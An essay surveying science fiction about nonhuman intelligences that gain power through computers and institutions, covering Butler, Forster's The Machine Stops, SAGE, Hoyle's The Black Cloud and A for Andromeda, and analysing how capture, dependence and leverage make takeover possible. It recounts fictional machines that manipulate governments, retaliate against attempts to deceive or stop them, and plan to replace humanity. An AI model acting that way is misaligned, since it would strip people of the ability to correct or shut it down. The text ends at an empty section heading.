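# Science fiction about alien and artificial intelligences that take control through computers, and its influence on fears of AI takeover

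## What these stories are about and where they began

Since the 1940s, novels, short stories, films and television serials have depicted nonhuman intelligences gaining power over governments, armies and economies through the machines people use to make decisions and communicate. Sometimes the intelligence comes from space, as in the British astronomer Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud* (1957) and the television serial *A for Andromeda* (1961), which he wrote with John Elliot. More often people build it, as in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), about a computer in charge of nuclear weapons.

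These plots also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). People who worry that AI systems could one day take power from humans often hear that they got the idea from films. That may be true in some cases, but a resemblance between a story and a later fear isn't enough to prove it. The story may have caused the fear, or the author and the worried researcher may have drawn similar conclusions from the same machines and institutions.

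### Takeover without an army

A takeover is a lasting transfer of power over human affairs to an intelligence that people can no longer overrule. A computer that seizes a missile base for an afternoon before someone shuts it off has not taken over. In most of these stories the power passes through a decision system, meaning the people, procedures and machines by which an institution gathers information, chooses and gives orders. Ministries, general staffs and bank loan departments all have one. Capture means gaining effective control of a decision system while its outward form stays in place.

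Capture can happen undramatically, in an ordinary office. Suppose a town council buys a program that reads applications for help with rent and recommends yes or no, and an official signs each decision. In the first year, she checks the recommendations against the files and finds few mistakes. By the third year, she has two hundred files a day and signs whatever is on the screen, and the colleagues who knew how to assess a claim by hand have retired. Applicants can still appeal, but an appeal now means that somebody runs the program again. The decisions still go out on the same letterhead with the same signature, but the program now makes them. Nobody planned this change, and the program has no plans of its own.

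The council has not yet suffered a loss of control, which means that the people responsible for a machine cannot correct it or switch it off. The council could still hire assessors and go back to paper, but it doesn't because a backlog would pile up within a week. That backlog is a form of leverage, which is whatever makes people comply with the intelligence, whether weapons, information, wealth, dependence or persuasion. In the rent office, the only leverage is dependence. Fiction usually adds another kind and, most importantly, a mind that can use the leverage on purpose.

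The capture story differs from two better-known kinds of science fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers revolt and kill every human but one. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians land in England with heat rays. In both, the attackers rely on force, people know they are at war, and human institutions matter mainly as obstacles. In a capture story, the attacker takes control through those institutions. Ministers keep signing documents and generals keep giving orders, and much of the suspense lies in when somebody will notice that the orders come from elsewhere. These kinds of story overlap, because a captured army can still use force, and several of the fictional computers threaten people with missiles that those people put under their control.

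Five questions bring out how one such plot differs from another:

1. How does the intelligence get in? It may need a government contract, a radio receiver or only a telephone line.
2. What does it control? A machine that gives advice has a different sort of power from one that pays wages or launches rockets.
3. Why do people keep it running? For much of the story somebody usually has a hand near the switch, and the author has to explain why the hand stays still.
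4. What does it want? The answers run from nothing at all, through survival, to the happiness of mankind.
5. Can it be stopped, and if so by whom, at what price and until when?

The best test of a plot is probably whether it explains why people keep the machine running. An author can excuse almost anything the machine does by calling it superhuman, but the human characters still have to act as real people would.

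### Samuel Butler and the machines that people look after

The basic idea is much older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who spent four years in the colony. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a study of mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, he obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. In late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory.

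In the letter he applies Darwin to engineering. Machines, he suggests, have descended from the lever as animals have from simpler animals, through a kind of natural selection in which people build more of the machines that serve them well. He notes that the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive the clock to extinction. He argues that people are building their own successor as master of the earth. Each year, he says, they give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and this self-regulation will be to machines what intellect has been to humanity.

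Butler's machines gain ground without fighting, because people tend them, and he points to the number who already spend their working lives doing so. He expects that man will eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and that the arrangement will be comfortable. Machines will treat people kindly because they need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. Butler argues that people have an interest in helping machines reproduce, even though the machines' dependence should give humanity leverage. Machines already help make other machines, and the only people who could halt the process benefit from it and want machines to do more.

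Butler closes by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if readers object that this is impossible, their objection proves that their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was, but a letter that looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines" is at least partly a joke. The closing argument is also weaker than it looks, because people cannot give up wheat either, yet it does not govern them. Depending on something gives it power over us only if it can threaten to withdraw, and Butler never shows how a steam engine would come to do that. He describes how people might lose the ability to refuse machines, but it was later writers who added a ruler that exploits this.

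Butler's letter grew into *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872 about an imaginary country. In a preface to the revised edition, more than thirty years after the letter appeared in a newspaper, he recalled that it was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel the argument becomes a learned treatise, and the people of Erewhon act on it by destroying their more recent machinery. In Butler's story, then, the machines can be stopped if a whole nation agrees to live without them and acts early enough. The mathematician Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in 1951, when he spoke about machines that think.

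### E. M. Forster and the machine that nobody understands

Forster (1909) set *The Machine Stops* in the kind of comfortable servitude that Butler had placed in the distant future. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small hexagonal room with buttons for food, music, a hot bath and conversation. A single worldwide Machine supplies everything, including the air. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets one in person. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, wants to see her "not through the Machine" and to visit the surface.

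These people's ancestors built the Machine for comfort, and it gained control by working well, not by conquest. It controls far more than any government does, although committees still issue the announcements. It sets the size of the beds. When Kuno asks to become a father, the Committee refuses because it considers him a type not worth passing on. Vashti sometimes applies for euthanasia, and the Machine refuses because deaths may not outnumber births. When Kuno climbs out through a forgotten ventilation shaft, the long white worms of the Mending Apparatus, the Machine's repair system, drag him back underground.

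Forster explains precisely why people keep relying on the Machine. Each year they serve it with more efficiency and less intelligence. Each worker knows his own duties better and his neighbour's less, until no one understands the whole. The men who did have died and left instructions, and their successors have each mastered only a portion. Then the authorities abolish respirators, which people need to survive on the surface. Few object, because few had wanted to go. The change seems minor, but it removes the only way of living outside the system. People then begin praying to the instruction manual, though officially the Machine remains a human tool, and Forster writes that "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand."

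The breakdown begins with a fault in the music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to take the matter to the Central Committee. She learns that the Central Committee accepts no personal complaints, and that the Committee of the Mending Apparatus must forward hers in its turn. She gets used to the noise, and others get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. People grow angry when beds fail to appear all over the world, and the Committee of the Mending Apparatus calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Some people discuss emergency measures, and somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the workings of the central power station in France. Then communication stops everywhere at once, the light and air fail, and some of the dying shout for respirators in the tunnels.

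This is barely a takeover by the definition above, because it is doubtful that the Machine has a mind. Kuno thinks it has escaped its makers' control. He tells his mother that it develops, "but not on our lines", and that it would let people die if it could work without them. The narrator speaks at times of what the Machine desires, but he attributes the great changes to some pressure of unknown origin, not to the Machine or the Central Committee. The Machine is closer to the rent office than to a tyrant, because nobody controls the decision system any more. Loss of control is still complete, since people cannot survive without the Machine and cannot keep it running. The one way out Forster offers is on the surface, where Kuno claims to have met people who survive by hiding in the mist and the ferns.

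Engelsberg Ideas, in its *Great Books* series, notes that for much of the twentieth century critics mostly ignored this story or treated it as a youthful folly. That reception is a reason to be cautious about tracing the computer tyrants of the 1950s and 1960s back to it. Some later writers surely read it, but showing that it influenced a particular work requires specific evidence.

### The computer enters the war room

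Butler could cite steam engines, and Forster the telephone and the pneumatic post, but no machine of their time could take in reports about the world and work out how to respond to them. By the 1950s such machines existed. In 1950 scientists used ENIAC, an American computer designed to calculate artillery tables, to make the first weather forecasts by electronic computer. In 1951 the United States Census Bureau received a UNIVAC, one of the first computers sold commercially. The largest computer project was in defence.

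After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic weapon on 29 August 1949, George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited an American radar station. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of his efforts, he found equipment left over from the Second World War and operators with minimal training. A bomber flying low could slip between the widely spaced radars and reach almost any city in the country. The remedy was to place many radars close together and send their signals to a central computer, which would work out the aircraft's positions while they were still in flight. Manufacturers took Valley for a crackpot. He found a suitable computer at MIT, a half-built machine called Whirlwind whose sponsor was about to abandon it. In September 1950 an aircraft flew past a radar at Hanscom Field, the signal travelled down a telephone line, and the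 result appeared on Whirlwind's screen.

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, came out of this. Radars sent their detections by telephone line to a direction centre, where a computer combined them into tracks. The centre alerted air bases and missile batteries, assigned interceptors, and sent them updated positions until they met the target. The pilots then reported back so that the centre could tell whether a second attempt was needed. The full system had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres above them. Each direction centre's computer weighed 250 tons and consisted of two complete machines, so that one could take over from the other. Both were down for maintenance at the same time for an average of less than four hours a year. IBM, which built the hardware, gives the usual estimate of the total cost as around 8 billion dollars and says the machine could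 calculate by itself the most effective use of missiles and aircraft against an attack.

The word "semi-automatic" was accurate. Each direction centre had more than a hundred operator stations, and according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, operators could request information about an object on the screen and use a light gun to give it an identification number. But they saw only the computer's interpretation of the radar signals, and in a raid they would have had little time and no obvious means to check it. SAGE had no aims of its own, and nobody lost control of it. But it gave writers an arrangement in which one machine linked a country's radar to its weapons and the people at the consoles had good reason to trust it. A novelist only had to imagine that the machine had aims of its own.

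SAGE is also a real, much milder example of why people keep a machine running. According to the Computer History Museum, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963. It stayed in service until January 1984. Bombers still existed, so there was some reason to keep it, but it recalls the empty air-ships in Forster's story, which kept flying because that was easier than stopping them. The project also had a civilian offshoot, the automated airline reservation system Sabre.

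SAGE's clearest connection to science fiction is that film and television companies used its components as scenery, including in *Battlestar Galactica* in the 1970s. The dates make it less likely that SAGE directly inspired the earliest stories. IBM showed a prototype of the computer in 1956, but the first direction centre, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, did not begin operating until 1 July 1958, a year after Hoyle published *The Black Cloud*.

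## The Black Cloud: an alien, a team of scientists and the governments between them

In *The Black Cloud*, a few scientists in an English manor house learn to overrule governments because only they can talk to the alien, a vast intelligent cloud of gas. The Cloud captures no computer or ministry and doesn't try to govern anyone. The novel's computers only calculate, and none has aims of its own or controls a weapon. The book belongs among stories of takeover because a small group with sole access to a superior intelligence can borrow much of its power, even if the intelligence itself has no interest in ruling.

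Fred Hoyle (1915–2001) had seen scientists become useful to a government during the Second World War, when he worked on British radar with Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, as *"All that matter ... in one Big Bang ...," & other cosmological singularities* (2018) recounts. In 1948 the three men proposed the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and new matter keeps forming as the galaxies move apart. Hoyle also gave the rival Big Bang theory its name. He first used the phrase in a BBC radio talk on 28 March 1949, according to *The meaning of "Big Bang"* (2025). The evidence later went against the steady-state theory, but Hoyle's account of how stars make the heavier elements has lasted. William Fowler, who won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for work on that subject, credited Hoyle with establishing the idea.

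In January 1956, Joseph Pawsey, a leading Australian radio astronomer, confidentially advised the Royal Society against making Fred Hoyle a Fellow, complaining that Hoyle did not separate his own tentative ideas from accepted ones. Tania Burchell quotes this opinion in her essay *The Black Cloud*, which matches the characters in Hoyle's novel of the same name to real astronomers. The society elected Hoyle anyway in 1957, the year the novel came out. He went on to produce nineteen works of science fiction, many with his son Geoffrey. According to *Fred Hoyle*, an exhibition by St John's College, Cambridge, he told a student newspaper in 1971 that he had written his first novel to explore ideas that science could not yet investigate.

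### How the scientists get a house of their own

In January 1964 a young astronomer in California compares two photographs of the same stretch of sky and finds that a dark patch has grown. The patch is a cloud hiding the stars behind it. It shows no sideways movement, so it must be heading for the solar system. Hoyle calculates its arrival in a footnote, with differential equations. An object of fixed size looks wider in proportion as it gets nearer, so a cloud that has widened by 5 per cent in a month has covered about a twentieth of the distance and needs roughly twenty months for the rest. It should arrive in August 1965.

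In England, meanwhile, an amateur astronomer reports that Jupiter and Saturn have strayed from their predicted positions. Chris Kingsley, a Cambridge professor and the hero of the book, suspects a hoax and spends a night preparing the university's electronic computer to check. He types his instructions on a special typewriter that punches holes in a strip of paper, and one misplaced hole among many thousands would ruin the calculation. Black Gate's *A Scientist's Science Fiction Novel*, a chapter-by-chapter account of the book, supports this detail from its reviewer's experience. He punched cards for a living in 1980, when a single typing error would void a run and set him back a day. Kingsley's run confirms the amateur's report, which points to an unseen body with about two-thirds of the mass of Jupiter. The photographs from California show the same body, so nobody has to take the computer's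 result on trust, as the operators of SAGE had to in an air raid.

The astronomers then argue about whether to tell their governments. Kingsley is against it because politicians cannot pass a law to stop the Cloud, but the others outvote him, and reports go to the President and the Prime Minister. Both governments choose secrecy. Kingsley has already sent cryptic letters to chosen colleagues around the world. When the security service raids his rooms and finds his list of recipients, the British government decides it must confine him with them. Francis Parkinson, the Prime Minister's secretary, proposes a research station at Nortonstowe, a manor house in the Cotswolds. Kingsley agrees, provided he gets whatever equipment he asks for and officials stay out. He invites some musicians to play there one evening, knowing that the guards will not let them leave. The government believes it has quarantined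 a group of troublesome men. In Burchell's reading, only Parkinson suspects that Kingsley arranged the confinement.

So the state pays for the laboratory, guards its gates and brings in the experts. Kingsley wants radio equipment most. He tells his colleagues about a coded system that can carry about a hundred times as much as ordinary radio, enough to send an hour and forty minutes of recorded speech in one minute. He expects it to let him dominate the airwaves during the emergency, and so rule the world for a while. He plans this before anyone knows that the Cloud is alive. *Fred Hoyle's "The Black Cloud"*, from Skulls in the Stars, suggests that he also has in mind a political role for his laboratory in whatever society comes afterwards.

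### The only place that can talk to the Cloud

The Cloud reflects extra sunlight onto the Earth as it approaches, and during June and July the heat kills millions. On 27 August the sun disappears. Rain and hurricanes follow, then snow, and by October a quarter of the world's population is dead. The Prime Minister comes to Nortonstowe to complain that the scientists promised him an emergency of about a month. They had assumed the Cloud would sweep past, but it has stopped around the sun, and they cannot tell him when it will leave. Later that month it thins and settles into a disc, and full sunlight returns by 24 October.

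By then the Cloud has disrupted long-distance radio, which in the 1950s relied on the ionosphere, a high layer of air in which sunlight has knocked electrons loose from their atoms. This layer reflects radio waves below a critical frequency back to the ground, while higher frequencies escape into space. As ordinary services fail, Kingsley's system comes into use, and governments have to go through Nortonstowe to reach one another.

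Soon its signals begin to fade too. Each time the team transmits, the ionisation of the atmosphere rises just enough to block the frequency in use, and when they change the frequency, the ionisation changes to match. This takes a great deal of energy, because the density of free electrons needed to block a signal increases with the square of its frequency. After a couple of trials the team stops believing in coincidence and looks for the source of the power. The Cloud is the only plausible one, and if it is alive, that would also explain why all their predictions of its movements have failed.

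The scientists decide to talk to the Cloud, sending it science and mathematics and leaving it to work out English by itself. It replies that they should mark their messages with a code so it can tell them apart from other signals. It also says it is surprised to find technically skilled animals on a planet. It explains that gravity keeps planetary creatures small and forces them to spend their growth on muscle and skull, while a planet catches so little starlight that its animals must fight over food. The Cloud makes basic chemicals ten billion times as fast as the whole surface of the Earth. According to *The Black Cloud*, Darling's encyclopedia entry on the novel, the Cloud is half a billion years old and as big as the orbit of Venus, and it can add to the networks of molecules that form its brain at will.

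The scientists build a machine that speaks the Cloud's replies in the voice of Joe Stoddard, the Nortonstowe gardener, and they start calling the Cloud Joe. Penguin says on its page for *The Black Cloud* that Hoyle foretold artificial intelligence and text-to-speech. The text-to-speech claim is reasonable, but calling the Cloud artificial intelligence is a stretch, since it is not artificial and believes that there was never a first member of its kind.

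Only Nortonstowe can converse with the Cloud, because only Kingsley and Harry Leicester, an Australian radio astronomer, know the code that the Cloud requested as a convenience. An American team transmits without the code and gets no answer. The scientists let governments listen to the conversations but not take part. Ministers have to rely on Kingsley to put questions to the Cloud or to check what he has told it, and they hear its voice through a machine that his staff built.

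### Borrowed threats and returned rockets

The advisers then begin to give orders. They demand time to negotiate with the Cloud and warn governments that they will otherwise provoke it into attacking. In *When the Darkness Comes*, James Davis Nicoll describes this as holding governments hostage, and finds it surprising that none of the missiles launched later in the book were aimed at Nortonstowe. He adds that even Hoyle, who has a low opinion of politicians, concedes that they were right to object.

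Kingsley's threat works because nobody outside can test it. Only the Cloud knows whether it would attack at his prompting, and he controls the only line to it. Bombing the house would destroy that line, and soldiers who captured the house would still need the code. Kingsley has more leverage than the rent office, which had only a backlog to protect it, because the governments depend on him and also fear an overwhelming weapon. But the weapon isn't his, and the Cloud never offers to act as his enforcer. The governments keep their cabinets and armies but lose the ability to deal directly with the Cloud, which now matters most to their survival.

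The United States and the Soviet Union try to remove the weapon by firing rockets carrying hydrogen bombs into the Cloud, hoping more to poison it than to blow it apart. The scientists believe that the Cloud may stay for fifty or a hundred years. They debate what it might do if the attack fails, and decide to warn it. The Cloud answers that it will send the rockets back the way they came, and the scientists pass this on to Washington and Moscow, aware that their own side must now regard them as traitors. The returned bombs hit three cities, including El Paso, Texas, but the Cloud takes no other revenge.

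Simon Lee, a law professor writing in The Open University's *Fred Hoyle's The Black Cloud* (2020), defends the scientists. He compares them to whistleblowers, calls the rocket attack unjustified, and thinks some courts would have protected them. The comparison fits the warning, which may have spared the world something much worse, though three cities still suffered because the governments chose to attack. The comparison is harder to apply to the threats. A whistleblower gives outsiders information that those in power are hiding, whereas Kingsley had kept the code to himself and used his position to tell elected governments what to do.

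### Two deaths and a roll of tape

Shortly after the rocket attack, the Cloud announces that it will leave in about ten days. It has been wondering whether a still larger intelligence decides how matter behaves. Two billion years ago, another member of its kind claimed to have solved such problems and then fell silent. The same thing happened about 400 million years ago. Now it has happened again, a little over two light years away, and the Cloud must investigate because it is the nearest neighbour. *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025) recalls that some of its fellows have blamed an abnormal neurological condition followed by suicide, a theory the Cloud finds implausible. Burchell instead attributes the departure to human religion, which he says has infected the Cloud with a longing for its creator. The Cloud's speech, which Black Gate quotes at length, supports the simpler explanation that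 it is leaving to investigate the silence.

Before the Cloud leaves, the scientists ask whether it could teach them some of what it knows. It suggests sending its language directly into a human mind through a bank of electronic screens. Dave Weichart, a brilliant young American, volunteers. He sits before the screens for hours as if hypnotised, his temperature climbs, and he dies. Kingsley insists on going next and asks for a slower transmission. He lasts longer, but he dies too. When he briefly comes to his senses before his death, he says the difficulty is fitting entirely new ideas to those he already holds, like putting modern science into the head of an ancient Greek. He adds that a simpler mind, such as Joe the gardener's, might have done better.

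Nicoll points out that this is an awkward moment for a character whose opinions so often match Hoyle's. The Cloud believes it can pass its wisdom on to people without killing them, and it is wrong twice. It is much more intelligent than they are but knows little about human brains, and the scientists can only test its plan by trying it. Kingsley has told others throughout the book to defer to those who understand more, and he dies because he defers to the Cloud.

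In the official version Kingsley takes the blame, and his colleagues escape punishment. Parkinson, whose influence is growing, persuades the British government to leave its own citizens alone and to refuse to deport the foreigners. Leicester disappears at sea on his way home to Australia. John McNeil, another of the Nortonstowe group, keeps the code on a roll of punched paper tape. When he dies some fifty years later, his executor finds it, has copies made and asks whether people would rather stay important in a tiny world or become insignificant in a bigger one. The ending is attractive, but it's odd that McNeil had apparently kept the code from the public for half a century, when it could call back a being that had nearly destroyed them. Everyone else gets to consider the question only because he died.

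### Kingsley's case for rule by scientists

Kingsley tells Geoff Marlowe, an American colleague, that society has modern technology but an archaic social order, with politicians at the top, then the military, "and the real brains at the bottom". He thinks the technology depends on thinking in numbers and the social order on thinking in words, and that these two kinds of mind are incompatible. Hoyle illustrates the second kind with the Home Secretary, who talks only to produce a planned reaction in the listener and will use flattery, social pressure or threats to get it, whereas for Kingsley logic is nearly everything. Oikofuge's *Fred Hoyle*, an essay on three of Hoyle's novels, quotes an exchange in which the Home Secretary assures Kingsley that the government will prepare for the worst. Kingsley replies that the worst is the death of every person, animal and plant, and asks what form the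 preparations will take.

The joke is good and exposes an empty phrase, but the case for putting scientists in charge is weaker, because Kingsley cannot stop the Cloud either. His forecasts fail repeatedly because he assumes, understandably, that the Cloud is drifting and not alive. Helping most people through the disaster is administrative work, such as moving, sheltering and feeding them. Nicoll notes that in the novel most of the great powers do try to save as many people as they can once they have secured their own survival, though nobody seems to organise help for Africa, and China lets the Cloud rid it of Tibetans and Mongolians. That record justifies a good deal of anger at governments, but it doesn't show that the men at Nortonstowe, who spend the catastrophe in a comfortable house with resident musicians, would have done better. Kingsley also gets what he wants from governments through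 manoeuvre and threats, which are the methods Hoyle holds against the Home Secretary.

How far Hoyle agreed with his hero, Kingsley, is uncertain. In the preface he warns that identifying a character's strong opinions with the author's "may be unwarranted". Oikofuge doubts this disclaimer because rule by scientists recurs so often in his later books. In *Ossian's Ride* (1959), a corporation with astonishing technology makes Ireland rich and turns it into something of a police state, and Hoyle turns out to sympathize with the corporation. Burchell also thinks Kingsley's speeches express Hoyle's own complaints. She adds that Hoyle soon campaigned successfully for a real institute of theoretical astronomy at Cambridge.

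Other scientists had shared this daydream. Skulls in the Stars mentions *His Wisdom the Defender* (1900), by the astronomer Simon Newcomb, in which a scientist disarms the world's armies on his own authority, and *The Man Who Rocked the Earth* (1915), co-written by the physicist Robert W. Wood, in which a scientist threatens destruction unless the nations make peace. After 1945, vanity was not the only reason for it. *An End to History* (1977), an essay in The Johns Hopkins Magazine, describes how the war brought American physicists money and prestige, but also secrecy rules, loyalty tests and official control. The physicist P. W. Bridgman complained that society was claiming "the right of the stupid to exploit the bright", a complaint Kingsley could have made. The parallel is loose because Hoyle worked in Britain, but a hero who takes the government's equipment and locks out its officials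 would have appealed to many physicists of the time.

The same essay discusses "The Voice of the Dolphins" (1961), by Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb. In the story, nobody heeds scientists' advice on world problems until a group of researchers claims to have learned the language of dolphins, which are supposedly cleverer than people. The researchers then write excellent answers on hunger and disarmament and attribute them to the dolphins. Hoyle's Cloud is real, and his scientists report it honestly as far as a reader can tell, but a government in the position of Hoyle's could not easily have told honest reporting from invention. A group that alone can interpret an intelligence gains authority from it, and would gain much the same authority if the intelligence did not exist.

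Early reviewers found most of this amusing. Kirkus Reviews enjoyed the way Hoyle prods the politicians in *The Black Cloud*. The astronomer Robert S. Richardson (1958), reviewing the book for Caltech's magazine, found the officials bungling badly and the fictional astronomers so enterprising that he wished there were more like them in real life. The Spectator (1957) came closest to alarm. Its reviewer noted that the hero bullied "abject" politicians and hardly cared about the masses who were dying, and called this the one "slightly chilling" note in a delightful book. Later readers have been harder on Kingsley. Robshaw (2010), in *The Black Cloud, By Fred Hoyle*, drily describes him as "always right" and probably a self-portrait, and Nicoll thinks the governments had reason to fear him. These reviews are too few to establish a change in public feeling.

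### Must an alien mind be evil?

While the politicians worry that the Cloud could destroy the Earth, the characters discuss why people assume that it would want to. One asks whether it is axiomatic that a non-human intelligence must be evil. Another supposes that it is, since ninety-nine per cent of stories about such beings make them villains. He had always thought this was because convincing villains are hard to invent, but he wonders whether there is a deeper reason. They also suggest that people fear whatever they don't understand. Hoyle was already joking in 1957 about people who get their expectations of alien minds from science fiction.

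Hoyle's Cloud is a deliberate exception. It is courteous, curious and discerning. When the scientists play it Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata, it asks to hear the first movement again about 30 per cent faster, which, as Oikofuge explains, restores the tempo that Beethoven marked and most pianists ignore. After returning the rockets, it resumes its conversation with the scientists.

The Cloud kills a quarter of humanity while feeding on sunlight, before it knows that anyone is there. The characters debate whether it is wicked, which leaves little room for the fact that the worst harm in the book comes from a creature that bears nobody any ill will. Weichart and Kingsley later die when it tries to teach them what it knows, despite its good intentions. The politicians have good reason to be frightened of the Cloud, although they misjudge its motives and wrongly think that rockets will help.

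Humans cannot make the Cloud leave. It goes for its own reasons, and if it had chosen to stay for a century, they would have had to live with its shadow falling on the Earth twice a year. In his afterword to the 2010 Penguin edition, the biologist Richard Dawkins praises Hoyle for seeing that a superior intelligence might not need to invade the Earth, because it could get what it wanted from a distance. The Cloud is a weak example of this, since it wants only sunlight and has to come close to the sun to get it. Hoyle's later serial *A for Andromeda* illustrates the idea better, because only a radio message arrives.

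## A for Andromeda: a radio message that builds a computer

In *A for Andromeda*, aliens send a radio message instead of travelling to Earth. A British radio telescope picks up the signal, which contains the design for a computer, a program to run on it and data for the program, and people build the machine. The computer gives the British government one useful thing after another while it prepares to displace the human race. The BBC broadcast the serial in seven weekly parts from 3 October 1961.

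Hoyle drew on the new search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which consists mainly of listening for radio signals from other stars. In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake had begun Project Ozma, the first such radio search. The giant telescope at Jodrell Bank in Cheshire was another inspiration, according to daviddarling.info. We Are Cult's *Sixty Years Of ‘A for Andromeda’* recounts that Hoyle told the story to BBC writers and producers over a couple of hours in a Cambridge pub. John Elliot turned it into scripts and then a novel.

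The first episode, in 1961, had 7.5 million viewers, and by the end of the serial the audience had grown to 12.9 million, roughly one Briton in four. Many viewers told the BBC's researchers that it was slow and full of scientific terms, but they liked it more as it went on. One man wrote to the *Radio Times* to tell other readers that DNA was a real substance. The audience figures don't measure what viewers thought about computers afterwards.

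### What each institution gains by saying yes

The story opens in 1970, with Britain dependent on the United States for its defence. Nicoll (2018), in *Static Connection*, notes that the country has one achievement left to be proud of, the new radio telescope at Bouldershaw Fell. The telescope picks up a repeating signal shortly before its official opening. John Fleming, one of the two young scientists who designed the telescope, realises that the signal is a computer program. His employer, the Ministry of Defence, threatens to dismiss him if he talks, according to the episode guide at TheTVDB. The ministry therefore has the message to itself, but cannot yet read it.

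Accounts disagree about how far the signal travelled. Some put its source in the Andromeda galaxy, about two and a half million light years away. Time, reviewing the novel, gave the distance as a thousand million million miles, which is about 170 light years, and an online synopsis titled *A for Andromeda* gives 200. Even at the shortest of these distances, the message must have been sent around 1800, before anyone on Earth had a radio. The senders could not have known what kind of computer would receive their program, so they sent the design for one.

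Fleming urges the government to build it. Oikofuge quotes the scene in which a minister asks whether strangers in a distant part of the galaxy would be likely to send plans for just the type of machine people already use. Fleming answers that it happened. The minister's question is a good one and should have led him to ask what the strangers wanted. Instead, the government approves the project and puts it at Thorness, a rocket research base in Scotland, under the Ministry of Defence with American military oversight. Britain gets the most powerful computer in the world. For secrecy, the base keeps the only copies of the design in a vault, and Fleming has no key.

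Fleming turns against the machine almost as soon as he has got his way. Once running, it shows its builders formulae they recognise and learns from their answers how life on Earth works. Then it prints instructions for making living cells. Madeleine Dawnay, a biologist, joins the project to carry them out in a laboratory. She produces a jelly-like creature with one large eye, and the staff call it Cyclops. Fleming worries about what they are making but fails to stop it.

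Two metal terminals stand on either side of the computer's display, and Fleming works out that they can affect the brains of people nearby. Christine, a young assistant, falls under the machine's influence, takes hold of both terminals and dies of the shock. The authorities treat her death as an accident. The computer has recorded her body in detail, and its next instructions are for a human embryo. Fleming demands that his colleagues kill the embryo, but they ignore him, and within months it grows into a woman who looks like Christine. They name her Andromeda. The computer destroys Cyclops, since Andromeda is a much better agent. Julie Christie, then a drama student, played both Christine and Andromeda.

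Andromeda soon proves useful to the government. A foreign power, which in the novel is the Soviet Union, has been sending orbital missiles over Britain to show that it can. She works with the computer to design an interceptor, which shoots one down. Britain no longer has to rely wholly on the Americans for its defence, and ministers set Andromeda to work on industry and the economy as well.

She also develops an enzyme that heals damaged tissue. Nicoll points out that in the novel the computer has a sinister reason for supplying it: it had burned Andromeda's hands as a punishment. The government sells the rights to this valuable drug to Intel, an international conglomerate, in return for a trade deal. (The real Intel, which makes computer chips, was founded in 1968.) Intel had already been paying one of the government's own staff, Fleming's colleague Dennis Bridger, for secrets from Thorness.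 Bridger fell off a cliff while running from Judy Adamson, a Ministry of Defence agent.

By this point Dawnay has doubts too. She helps Fleming feed the computer a program meant to convince it that Andromeda is dead, but Andromeda discovers the deception and reverses it. The computer retaliates by corrupting the enzyme formula, which makes Dawnay and her assistants dangerously ill until Fleming works out the correct one. Fleming, Dawnay, Adamson and the head of the project, Professor Reinhart, all now want the machine stopped, but they can no longer shut it down because the military has taken charge of it, gaining a weapons designer that nobody else has.

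Nicoll describes the book's politicians as power-hungry and unprincipled, people who might accept human extinction if it came after their own deaths. But the plot would work almost as well with decent politicians, because they receive a real benefit each time they agree to something. A minister who refused the interceptor would have to explain why hostile missiles were still passing overhead. The rent office described earlier came to depend on its program gradually, without anyone planning it, whereas the computer at Thorness chooses what the government will depend on, starting with the things a frightened and declining power wants most.

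The computer never completes the takeover. The Prime Minister and the generals still make the decisions, and could still switch the machine off. Andromeda tells Fleming that she is the computer's slave and that it is working to take over humanity. According to Nicoll, the computer in the novel plans to replace people with its creators, and Andromeda is open about this because the computer is sure it has allowed for everything. It fails to foresee that Fleming will get into the computer room and destroy it with an axe.

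Andromeda, free of the computer's control, takes the copies of the message from the safe and burns them. The transmission from space has already stopped, so as far as anyone at Thorness knows, nobody can receive the design again. She and Fleming escape to an island, where she falls into a deep pool in a cave and apparently drowns, and soldiers bring him back. Destroying the computer with an axe is enough only because there was one machine and one set of plans, and the message was no longer being sent. Military secrecy kept critics away from the project, but it also made the project easy to destroy.

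### The sequel changes the aliens' purpose

*The Andromeda Breakthrough*, which the BBC broadcast in six parts in the summer of 1962, undoes that ending. Intel has used stolen plans to build a second computer in Azaran, a fictional Middle Eastern oil state. Andromeda has survived, and Intel kidnaps her, Fleming and Dawnay because it needs their help. It also backs a military coup in Azaran, according to fiction-tv.info's *The Andromeda Breakthrough Miniseries*. Bacteria that the computer designed have reached the oceans and are altering the atmosphere, which causes violent storms around the world. Dawnay makes another bacterium that destroys them.

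Fleming then learns why the aliens sent the message and finds a way to bring the machine under human control. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Andromeda Breakthrough, The*, the aliens have found that races living around yellow stars tend to wipe themselves out with nuclear weapons or other devices, and they administer "salutary shocks" to prevent this. SF Encyclopedia calls this explanation implausible, and Oikofuge considers it a contrived twist used to deliver a moral about science.

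The new purpose is certainly hard to reconcile with a machine that killed Christine and tried to kill Fleming. It also makes little practical difference to the people who receive the message, because a shock meant to do them good but that nearly suffocates everyone looks just like an attack until the survivors learn its purpose. They cannot infer the sender's intentions from what the instructions do, at least not in time.

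### Carrigan and the alien computer virus

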